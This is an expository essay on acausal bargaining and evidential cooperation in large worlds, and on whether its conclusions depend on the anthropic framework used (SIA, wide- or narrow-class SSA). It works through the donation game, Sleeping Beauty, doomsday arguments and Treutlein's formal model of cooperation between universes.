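# Anthropic reasoning and acausal bargaining: whether the results depend on the anthropic framework

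## What acausal bargaining is and where anthropic reasoning enters

Acausal bargaining is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another. Each gives something up to further the others' aims and expects them to do the same, either because they all reason alike or because each has a good model of how the rest will choose. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and its main application is to civilizations so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Anthropic reasoning is a topic in probability theory that concerns what an observer may infer from the fact that she exists and sees what she sees, such as how many other observers there are. It is relevant to acausal bargaining because the parties cannot observe one another.

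### The donation game

Douglas Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) describes games in which players must choose without conferring. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts one of them. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. The letter says that the organiser picked the twenty because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

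If all twenty cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each gets $5. A player does best by defecting while the others cooperate, which gets her $43, and worst by cooperating alone, which gets her nothing. Whatever the other nineteen do, she gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, therefore chooses D. No player's reply can affect another's, so D's only effect on a player's own balance is to add $5. Twenty such players go home with $5 each.

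Now suppose that the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, in identical surroundings. D still pays $5 more against any fixed set of replies. But if the copies reason deterministically, they will all send whatever she sends, so the outcomes worth $43 and $0 cannot occur. Everyone gets $38 if she sends C and $5 if she sends D. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen, including what it indicates about correlated choices elsewhere, so she should send C. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents that interact, uses EDT in the same way, with an agent treating its own deliberation as evidence about what similar deliberators will do.

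EDT can favour cooperating even if the players are not copies. Let p be the chance that any given other player cooperates if she cooperates, and q the chance that he does if she defects. Her expected payoff is 38p dollars from C and 38q + 5 dollars from D, so EDT favours C whenever p − q is more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points. The required gap shrinks as the number of players grows. With a million others, she breaks even at a gap of one in 400,000.

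Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it, and who all get the same one if they make no mistakes. When he tried a game of this kind on twenty friends, fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated did so for reasons unrelated to his argument.

If a player cooperates with her copies and collects $38, defenders of CDT will say that the copies would have cooperated anyway and that D would have earned her $43. No experiment can refute this, because it concerns the payoff of an act she did not take. The standard test case for this dispute is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford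 Neal (2026) notes that fifty-seven years of debate over the problem have produced no consensus. He sides with CDT and holds that the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player relative of the donation game) is to defect. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to engage in acausal bargaining, whatever she thinks about anthropics.

### Two ways to cooperate without contact

Writers on the subject have two mechanisms in mind, and they make different demands on the parties.

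In acausal trade, each agent acts on its model of what the other does in return. The entry *acausal trade* on the forum LessWrong describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They need not be similar, share any goals or have direct evidence of each other's existence, but each must infer some probability that a suitable partner exists. The natural policy for such an agent is to cooperate if and only if the other does. This risks circularity, because the first agent must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that can read each other's source code, some of which avoid this problem and cooperate. Humans have no such access to anyone's source code, and discussions of acausal trade are usually about superintelligent machines.

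Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means helping to realise the values of distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. The agent needs no model of any particular partner, only grounds for thinking that her choice is correlated with theirs. She also doesn't need direct reciprocity. She may help agents who could never help her, because doing so is evidence that other agents, who can help her, are also being helpful. Oesterheld regards ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which the correlation already exists, and he thinks that human beings could practise it now. His own name for it was multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which carried out some of the research, uses the newer name in its *Overview* and says that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

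### From twenty players to a large universe

The donation game has little practical importance on Earth. People already know a good deal about how others behave, so their own choices give them little further evidence, and there are relatively few other people. ECL applies the same reasoning where it might matter, in a universe large enough to hold a vast number of agents who will never meet.

A large universe compensates for weak correlation between agents' decisions. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with our decision about whether to cooperate. If a billion correlated agents remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. To support the assumption of a large universe, he cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular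 cosmological model. He also argues that even someone who gives only even odds to other civilizations existing should act mainly with the populous case in mind, because her decision matters more there. This argument works if she cares about total welfare, but if she cares about average welfare across the universe, she has more influence in a small universe and so may act as though she lives in one.

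The agents must also care about what happens in places they cannot reach, because a civilization indifferent to everything beyond its own region gains nothing from a kindness done elsewhere. And they must want different things, or they would have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it further, which she values at 1 unit, or build a flourishing society worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things but also full of misery, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike and both take the generous option, both do far better. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes this as a collective prisoner's dilemma between universes, in which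 the gains depend on what each party believes about the others' values and circumstances.

The step from the letter game to this one is open to serious doubt. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others. If so, someone who decides to help strangers learns mainly that her allies elsewhere are also helping strangers, at the expense of the values she shares with them, and little about whether strangers will help her. This difficulty doesn't show up in the donation game because every player there has her own bank account and nobody has allies.

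### Choosing before the news arrives

EDT has its own weakness, which Oesterheld illustrates with a story about a postal worker. A player is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when the postal worker tells her that he and his colleagues bet on these games, that they are almost never wrong, and that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her choice no longer gives her evidence about theirs, so she switches to defecting. The other players have all heard something similar and switched too. Everyone would have done better if they had all firmly committed beforehand to ignoring the tip.

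An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from a prior standpoint, before she learns who or where she is. The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone it predicts would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100, but the updateless agent still pays. This matters for anthropic reasoning because one's own existence is also evidence, and an agent who judges policies from a standpoint before that evidence may not need a theory of how to update on it.

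### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about one's own position in the world, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces them with a story that the philosopher John Perry told about himself. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. As the trail grew thicker with every lap, Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had known from the start that somebody's sack was leaking, but now he learned which shopper he was, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

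A mistake of this kind can affect a decision even for someone who accepts CDT. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If a faithful simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice helps cause what goes into the box, so Neal concludes that she should take only the closed box.

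Perry could resolve his ignorance by looking in his cart, but an inhabitant of one civilization among many would find it harder to learn which one is hers. She could in principle have a complete census of them all and still not know which entry was her own. In practice she has no census, so she has to guess what the universe as a whole is like from the little she knows about her own place in it.

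### What might depend on the framework

To bargain acausally, an agent must estimate how many other agents exist and what they value, without being able to observe them. Physics and biology provide some evidence. The agent's own existence provides more, because it shows that at least one civilization arose and had certain values, but how much more is disputed. Members of the only civilization in a universe would also find themselves existing, so it is unclear whether finding oneself here favours a universe with many civilizations over one with few. An anthropic framework is a rule for updating one's beliefs about the world on learning that one exists with certain observations. The two best-known frameworks, the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA), often give different results.

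The results about acausal bargaining could depend on the anthropic framework in three ways. The framework could determine whether to cooperate, how much cooperation gains, or how much each agent's values count. An answer about one of these may not apply to the others.

Take whether to cooperate. Change the donation game so that the organiser creates the players, 20 of them with probability 99% and 2,000 with probability 1%, and tells nobody which. Suppose that a player's cooperating raises each other player's chance of cooperating by one percentage point. Each of them is then worth two cents to her, and she needs more than 250 to make up for the $5 she forgoes. If she leaves the odds at 99 to 1, as SSA has it in this case, she expects about 39 other players, worth 78 cents, and defects. SIA multiplies each possibility by the number of players in it. The odds become almost even, she expects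 about 1,014 others, worth about $20, and she cooperates. (Whether someone who already counts correlated choices, as EDT does, may also multiply in this way is itself in dispute.)

If the two sizes are instead equally likely at the outset, she expects about $20 from the others' extra cooperation without the multiplication and about $40 with it. She should cooperate either way, so the framework changes only how much she expects to gain.

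In the donation game, a C benefits all the other players equally, so a cooperator doesn't have to decide whose values to serve. In ECL she has to divide her effort. Oesterheld recommends that all cooperators maximize one weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, in which common values count for more than rare ones. Suppose that under one anthropic framework she expects half of her partners to care mainly about suffering and half about art, and that under another she expects nine in ten to care mainly about suffering. Even if she expected the same number of partners and cooperated in both cases, she might divide her effort quite differently.

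## Rules for learning from one's own existence

Anthropic frameworks differ only in how they set one weight in an otherwise ordinary probability calculation. An observer starts with a prior probability for each possible world w, based on physics and whatever else she knows, before she takes her own existence into account. She multiplies each prior by a weight and rescales the results to add up to one. The weight depends on n(w), the number of observers in w, and n_o(w), the number of those with exactly her observations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) compares three rules for setting the weight.

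Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the weight is n_o(w), so a world with twice as many observers in her position as another gets twice the weight.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were randomly drawn from a group of observers, her reference class. If the class includes all observers (wide-class SSA), the weight is n_o(w)/n(w), the share of observers who see what she sees. If it includes only observers with exactly her observations (narrow-class SSA), the weight is 1 when n_o(w) is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so she only rules out worlds that contain no such observer.

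### One coin toss, three answers

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, in a red room. If it lands tails, he creates ten people, two in red rooms and eight in blue ones. Everyone knows the set-up, and people in rooms of the same colour have identical experiences. The rooms are dark at first. Then the lights come on, and an occupant sees that their room is red.

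| Framework | Weight on world w | Chance of heads in the dark | Chance of heads on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | n_o(w) | 1/11 | 1/3 |
| Wide-class SSA | n_o(w)/n(w) | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Narrow-class SSA | 1 if n_o(w) ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the dark, all the occupants share her observations, so the weights are 1 for heads and 10 for tails under SIA, and equal under either form of SSA. Once she sees red, the weights for heads and tails become 1 and 2 under SIA, and 1 and 1/5 under wide-class SSA. They remain equal under narrow-class SSA, because somebody sees red whether the coin lands heads or tails.

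On the narrow-class answers, her probability for heads can only stay at 1/2 or drop to zero when the lights come on, because seeing blue would rule out heads. In the dark she should expect to see red with probability 0.6, so her expected probability for heads after the lights come on is 0.3. This violates ordinary Bayesian reasoning, under which someone who expects new evidence to lower her confidence should lower it now.

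DiGiovanni traces the disagreement to two questions about any given world: how likely I was to exist in it, and how likely I was to be each of its observers if I did exist. If I was equally likely to be each observer, my chance of having these observations, given that I exist, is n_o(w)/n(w). Adding the assumption that I was certain to exist gives wide-class SSA. Assuming instead that my chance of existing is proportional to n(w) means multiplying the fraction by n(w), which gives SIA. Supporters of narrow-class SSA deny that I had a chance of being each observer, because they think I could only ever have been the person I am. DiGiovanni calls the chance of one's own existence a strange quantity. On this analysis, he finds wide-class SSA somewhat more compelling than SIA, and he has some sympathy for narrow-class SSA too.

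Older writing presents SIA a little differently. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, treats it as a general preference for hypotheses with many observers, which one might add to SSA. The two descriptions agree, because multiplying the preference's factor of n(w) by SSA's factor of n_o(w)/n(w) leaves n_o(w). This holds for any reference class that includes everyone with one's observations. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives this derivation and takes the disappearance of the reference class as a sign that neither assumption is fundamental.

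### Sleeping Beauty

Most arguments about these rules use one example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then give her a drug that puts her back to sleep and erases her memory of the day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this but cannot tell the Monday awakening from the Tuesday one. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

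Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty thought so on Sunday, knew then that she would wake whatever happened, and seems to have learned nothing since. Thirders answer 1/3. Elga argues that if the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday is as probable as tails-and-Tuesday. If someone then tells her that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally probable, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening, and a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet has an even chance of heads. So heads-and-Monday is as probable as tails-and-Monday. The three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and the coin lands heads in one of them, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

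A halfer has to give up one of these steps. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, describes two ways of doing so. Standard halfers raise heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Double halfers stay at 1/2, but must change the definition of conditional probability. Barlow, a probabilist, doubts that many of his colleagues would accept that change. He also reports a suggestion that most philosophers are thirders, and that this isn't apparent from the literature because people who consider a question settled seldom write papers about it.

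SIA yields 1/3, since tails produces two awakenings in Beauty's position and heads produces one. Narrow-class SSA yields 1/2 if the awakenings are exactly alike. Wide-class SSA has no fixed answer. If Beauty's awakenings are the only ones in the class, all the members share her observations and she stays at 1/2. But add N awakenings by other people, and her share becomes 1/(N + 1) on heads and 2/(N + 2) on tails. When N is large, the second is almost twice the first, and the answer is close to 1/3. So even a committed believer in SSA can end up a thirder if enough people live outside the experiment. (How Beauty should bet is a further problem, since on tails she bets twice.)

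Neal gives a similar case without amnesia. A sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. One of his children knows all this except which city comes first. Her mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child with him on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so the daughter should assign heads a probability of 1/3, as her mother would. If the reference class contains only the sailor's children, SSA gives 1/2, so the daughter would disagree with her mother even though they have the same information.

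### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. In the year 2100, physicists have two candidate theories of everything. T1 implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence favors neither, and a simple experiment will soon refute one of them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because T2 is about a trillion times more likely to be true. He would keep believing T2 even if the experiment came out against it, because, as Neal observes, the chance that somebody botched or faked an experiment is surely much greater than one in a trillion.

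Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defence of SIA in the journal *Synthese*, gives several replies. One, which he also credits to Joe Carlsmith's 2022 doctoral thesis, is that nobody should be certain of SIA. This makes the example much less extreme. If the philosopher divides his confidence equally between SIA and SSA, he starts with 75% on T2. An experimental result a thousand times likelier under T1 would then bring him to 99.7% on T1, and would also turn him against SIA. But this reply doesn't defend SIA itself, because the philosopher becomes more reasonable only by giving weight to SSA.

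Neal defends the reasoning directly with an example from astronomy. In 1983 Marochnik proposed that earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Before anyone has located the Sun, the odds under SIA are 10 to 1 against Marochnik, because his theory allows only a tenth as many observers. Astronomers then find that the Sun is inside the zone. This was certain under his theory and had a one in ten chance under the other, so the odds return to even. Under SSA they start even and end at 10 to 1 in Marochnik's favour. Neal thinks SIA is right here. Finding a certain fish in an acidic lake is no evidence that it lives only in acidic lakes, and one would have to look in another kind of lake to find out. He limits this defence to theories that differ in how densely observers occur, and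 thinks no clear conclusion is available when they differ in the size of the universe.

SIA also favors large populations less than the story suggests, because it counts only observers who share one's own observations. For example, the theory that bacteria are intelligent gains nothing from n_o(w). Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, but none has a human's observations. Under wide-class SSA, the theory loses by a factor of roughly 10^21, because humans would be a tiny share of intelligent beings.

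Adelstein's most ambitious reply imagines a vast number of eggs, of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. Someone who has hatched, he says, may conclude that probably all of them did, since her own egg was then much more likely to hatch. He supports this by imagining that each potential person had a few seconds to think inside the egg before its fate was decided, and argues that those few seconds can't matter. But they matter a great deal to an opponent of SIA. If every egg holds a thinker, both hypotheses contain the same number of observers, and hatching is something that happened to one of them. If the eggs are empty until they hatch, nobody existed beforehand who could learn whether she would hatch. The example will persuade those who already think of themselves as possible people who happened to become actual.

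Olle Häggström (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, adapts Bostrom's story into an objection to SSA. In his version, humanity has established that it is alone and has removed every risk of early extinction, so civilization will last as long as the universe does. T1 and T2 imply the same numbers of observers as in Bostrom's version, but they differ in how long they predict the universe will last. A philosopher who accepts SSA announces that T1 is a trillion times more likely, because people living as early as 2100 would make up a far smaller share of all observers under T2. If the two philosophers changed places, neither would ask the physicists to revise anything. Häggström concludes that the two stories give no reason to prefer either assumption, and he suspects that every theory will have some consequence of this kind.

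Adelstein, again citing Carlsmith, thinks the symmetry is imperfect. SIA can make one confident that a past event turned out in the way that produced many people, but people often accept unlikely past events because of what followed from them. SSA can make one confident about future events, which he finds much harder to believe.

### Doomsday and the choice of reference class

Häggström's story is a version of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. In Neal's numerical example, humanity will either die out after 10^11 people have lived or colonize the galaxy and reach 10^14, and the two outcomes seem equally likely at first. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having that birth rank is one in 10^11 if humanity dies out early and one in 10^14 if it does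 not, so the probability of colonizing the galaxy falls from 1/2 to about 0.001. Under SIA it stays at 1/2, because each history contains one person with your birth rank and memories.

Many people find the conclusion gloomy but not absurd, so critics look for cases in which it is absurd. Bostrom himself invented one, in which Adam and Eve are the only people and know that any child of theirs will lead to billions of descendants. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By SSA, Adam can now be nearly certain that the deer will come, since otherwise he would be one of the first two people among billions. Bostrom accepts that Adam is rational to expect this, but denies that Adam has any power over deer, and points out that sound probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that the objection is that Adam's evidence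 doesn't support the prediction, whether or not it turns out to be right, just as feeling lucky doesn't support a forecast of heads.

SSA is attractive because it avoids drawing conclusions about how common life is from the mere fact that we are alive. Bostrom notes that we would find intelligent life on Earth whether such life is common or rare, provided that it was likely to arise somewhere. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) consider someone who knows only that she exists, and who spreads her prior evenly over the orders of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. If she favours theories in proportion to how many people might have been her, she becomes 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. If she then divides by the number of observers, as SSA requires, she rules out only values so low that there would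 probably be no observers anywhere. Brewer and colleagues consider this the right result, and they accept the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N along with it.

The drawback of SSA is that someone must choose the reference class. The doomsday argument changes if the class includes the great apes or extinct species of *Homo*. If the class excludes people with computers in their brains, the argument may give us no reason to doubt that we will colonize the galaxy. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a prior, about which reasonable people may differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas deciding who counts as human is at most an ethical judgement. He argues that this decision should not affect whether we expect to reach other stars.

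Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is only apparent. They imagine a woman who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. Her birth there is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of whatever group she compares them with. If she widens the group from the United Kingdom to the world, the relevant share becomes the Welsh share of the United Kingdom multiplied by the British share of the world, and her evidence favours high values of both. They conclude that a larger reference class adds new questions without changing the answers to the old ones.

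This works if her uncertainty about one share is independent of her uncertainty about the other. It can fail if she has definite beliefs about the number of outsiders. In the doomsday example, suppose we know that 10^20 observers live on other planets. With only humans in the class, the odds against colonizing the galaxy are 1,000 to 1. With everyone in it, the total is about 10^20 whatever humanity does, so the odds move by about one part in a million. ECL assumes a universe full of other civilizations, so the choice of class still matters for an agent considering it.

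### Why the size of the world matters

In the coin-toss example, the rules of the experiment fixed how many people had the same observations. A physical theory rarely fixes this number. It implies that there will be some number n of observers but doesn't specify who they will be. Suppose each of them independently has a small chance q of having exactly my observations. Then the probability that somebody has them is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Narrow-class SSA rules out worlds where nobody has them, so it multiplies the theory's prior by this probability.

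Suppose q is one in a million and one theory implies ten times as many observers as another. If the numbers of observers are 1,000 and 10,000, the factors 1 − (1 − q)^n are about 0.001 and 0.01. Narrow-class SSA then favours the larger world by almost exactly ten to one, as SIA does, because the factor is close to nq when nq is small. If the numbers are 10 million and 100 million, both factors exceed 0.9999. Someone with my observations almost certainly exists on either theory, so narrow-class SSA no longer distinguishes between them, while SIA still favours the larger world by ten to one. Wide-class SSA favours neither world in either comparison, because the expected share of observers like me is always q.

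Neal reaches the same formula without mentioning reference classes. In his full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on the fact that someone in the universe has all your memories, including the trivial details. He insists on these details because leaving them out gives wrong answers. Suppose you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects in an experiment, each number being equally likely, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, q is 1/8, and the formula levels off well before n reaches 20, so you would think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one. If you also include details such as your hair colour and taste in music, q becomes tiny, and 20 subjects become twenty times as likely as one. This is correct, because you were twenty times as likely to be recruited if there were 20 subjects.

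For the same reason, Neal is a thirder about Sleeping Beauty. In practice, no two awakenings are exactly alike. For example, a fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Two awakenings therefore give Beauty's precise experience twice as many chances to occur as one. The halfer answer that narrow-class SSA gave earlier depends on the idealized assumption that the awakenings are identical.

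Neal roughly estimates how large a world must be before SIA and narrow-class SSA give different results. If each of the 10^11 neurons in a human brain stores a single bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Even with life around every star, the observable universe would contain only some 10^42 observers over its history. A second person with your memories therefore becomes likely only in a universe about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see. In any smaller universe, narrow-class SSA and full non-indexical conditioning are as presumptuous as SIA.

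ECL doesn't need exact duplicates, so it could work in a universe far smaller than Oesterheld's infinite one. But if the contents of that infinite universe vary enough, it contains every set of memories many times over. In such universes, the three rules give different results. When two theories differ only in the number of observers, narrow-class SSA now favours neither, like wide-class SSA, while SIA still favours the more populous one. When the number is the same but observers like me are more common on one theory, SIA and wide-class SSA favour that theory. Narrow-class SSA favours neither, because such observers exist on both.

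This indifference extends to ordinary evidence. In a large enough universe, some astronomers will measure the cosmic background radiation and get a wildly wrong result, through faulty equipment or chance. Bostrom calls the extreme cases freak observers, such as a brain with false memories that forms by chance in a black hole's emissions. So the fact that somebody got a given result is no evidence about the radiation. Under wide-class SSA or SIA, I can still learn from my own measurement, because more people get a given result in worlds where it is accurate. Under narrow-class SSA I can't, because my class contains only people with the same reading, and in some worlds all of them have been misled. Bostrom's solution requires a class at least somewhat wider than that. Neal instead sets such enormous universes aside, because he thinks they would also cause serious trouble for common ideas about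 decisions and ethics. Someone who wants to cooperate across an infinite universe can't do that. If she keeps the narrow class, she can't learn from her telescope which universe she is in, and any reason to use its readings will have to come from her decision theory.

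## The beliefs that a model of the bargain needs

An anthropic framework can affect a bargain only through the beliefs the parties use to decide whether and how to cooperate. Treutlein's model of ECL makes those beliefs explicit.

### Players and types

The model has n players, each a universe that contains one civilization and has no contact with the others. A player's type consists of its values and its situation, including what it can do for the values of others. Every player knows n and the prior probability of each way of assigning types to players, but learns only its own type.

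Treutlein makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that utilities are additive, so a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each universe, and what happens in one universe doesn't change the value of what happens in another. This suits total utilitarians, who add up welfare wherever it occurs, but not average utilitarians or anyone who thinks that a good matters less if there is plenty of it elsewhere. The second is anonymity, meaning that a player's type matters but not which universe it lives in.

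Let u(t′, t) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. Let p(t′|t) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player having type t′. Then a player of type t has expected utility

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types, including t itself. The first term is what the player does for its own values, and the rest is what it expects from the other n − 1 players.

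Treutlein's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the formula works. There are two types, and each player is equally likely to be either type, whatever the others are. A player who cooperates produces 2 for each type. One who acts selfishly produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all players make the same choice. With two players, cooperating gives each of them 2 from itself and 2 from the other, or 4 in all. Acting selfishly is better, because it gives each player 3 from itself and, half the time, 3 from the other, which averages 4.5. But when each player interacts with ten others, cooperating gives 2 + 20 = 22, which is more than the average of 3 + 15 = 18 from acting selfishly.

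### Why the number of players drops out

The player's own sacrifice explains the difference. It costs 1 in either game, which is a lot next to what one partner might contribute and little next to what ten might. If n is large enough, the first term of the formula hardly matters. Everything else contains the factor n − 1, which cancels when the player compares two policies. A compromise then benefits type t if

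Σ p(t′|t) × (gain from each player of type t′) ≥ p(t|t) × (loss from each player of type t),

where the sum now covers only the other types. The gain is how much more a player of type t′ produces for type t under the compromise than when it serves only its own values. The loss is how much less a player of type t produces for its own type. (Treutlein's summary prints the difference on the left with its sign reversed, but a later corollary has it this way round.)

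In the prisoner's dilemma, each player of the other type who switches to cooperating brings a gain of 2, and each player of one's own type who switches brings a loss of 1. Let n be the total number of players and x the probability that another player has the other type. Cooperation is worthwhile if 2(n − 1)x is at least 1 + (n − 1)(1 − x), so x must be at least n/(3(n − 1)). This threshold is 67% with one other player, 50% with two, 37% with ten and 33.7% with a hundred, and it never falls below a third. A player who knows that there are at least a thousand others therefore gains almost nothing, for this decision, by learning whether there are a million.

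When a player cooperates in a large universe, most of the loss to her values occurs outside her own civilization. If everyone like her cooperates, everyone who shares her values devotes fewer resources to them, and she cares about that wherever it happens. Her decision therefore depends on the proportions of the types.

Only the proportions among players whose choices are correlated with hers matter. Treutlein extends the model by dividing each type into cooperators, who reason alike, and others, who act independently of them. When n is large, it does not matter if most players are in the second group, as long as the fraction is the same for every type. But if half of the player's own type reason as she does and only a tenth of the other type do, the condition becomes 0.2x ≥ 0.5(1 − x), and x must now be at least 71%. A larger universe does not address DiGiovanni's worry that agents correlate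 mainly with those who share their values, because that worry is about the ratio between these two fractions.

The cancelling can fail if there are nearly as many types as players. If a million civilizations have a million different sets of values, a player expects only about one other player of any given type, and (n − 1)p(t′|t) stays near 1 as n grows. Treutlein notes that the situation may then resemble a game with few players.

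### Settling on one compromise

So far, cooperating has been a single act, but a real civilization would have to decide how much to do for each set of values. Oesterheld's answer is that all cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of utilities. Treutlein supports this by proving that players who use different weights miss possible gains if utilities are additive and the options vary smoothly. When the weights differ, one player can help a third party while giving up less than another player would, so both could do better by shifting their efforts in opposite directions.

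To choose the weights, Oesterheld suggested scaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance. In Treutlein's counterexample, one player can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. Equalizing the variances still requires the first player to give up the unit. A rational player who expected to lose from a compromise would not join it, so Treutlein looks for a rule under which everyone gains.

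His candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets without a deal. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount that the two spend on her goals. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns in each place, where s units give him a utility of √(2s). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.85.

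Nobody makes or accepts offers in ECL, but Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could still serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. The Nash solution follows from a short list of plausible axioms, and economists have written far more about it than about its main rival. He admits that it may be prominent on Earth partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

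When players are uncertain of one another's types, Treutlein uses Harsanyi and Selten's version of the Nash bargaining solution, which raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability. In his example, one type makes up three quarters of the players in expectation and another makes up a quarter. They would get 0.75 and 0.25 by serving only themselves, and they get about 0.92 and 0.39 under the compromise. The common type still gets more, but the rare type gains more in proportion to what it had. The anthropic framework doesn't change the exponents, because they are probabilities from before any player learns its type. It affects the bargain through p(t′|t), which determines how much each type expects to gain.

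One also has to show that cooperating can be rational for every player at once. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its act while the others' acts stay fixed. With additive utilities, this means that everyone serves only its own values. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. This is a shared set of beliefs about how everyone will act, in which choices may be correlated. Each act that has any chance of being chosen must have the highest expected utility, given what choosing it indicates about the other players. (Probabilities conditional on an act that nobody will perform are undefined, so the definition takes a limit in which every act has a small but shrinking chance.)

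Such equilibria are easy to find. Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that an outcome is an equilibrium of this kind if every type does at least as well as it would if everyone acted selfishly. The Nash bargaining solution meets this condition, as do many other outcomes. In the proof, each player believes that the others will act selfishly if it departs from the compromise. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone has reason to believe this, and Treutlein lists how to justify the belief as an open problem.

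### The anthropic update inside the model

Players in the model learn their own types and update the prior on them. Treutlein evaluates policies after this update so that different types can hold different beliefs, and he refers readers elsewhere for the debate over whether players should update at all. A civilization that learns its type learns that a civilization with its values and circumstances exists, and that it is that civilization. This is already an anthropic update, even though n is fixed.

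Suppose k(w) of the n players have type t in a possible world w. Since the model is anonymous, a given player's chance of having type t in that world is k(w)/n. A player that learns it has type t multiplies the prior probability of w by this fraction. If we treat each civilization as one observer, and its type as everything it observes, k(w)/n is also the weight that wide-class SSA gives to w. SIA uses k(w), which is n times as large. Because n is the same in every world, this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so the two rules agree. Narrow-class SSA instead gives the same weight to every world in which k(w) is at least 1.

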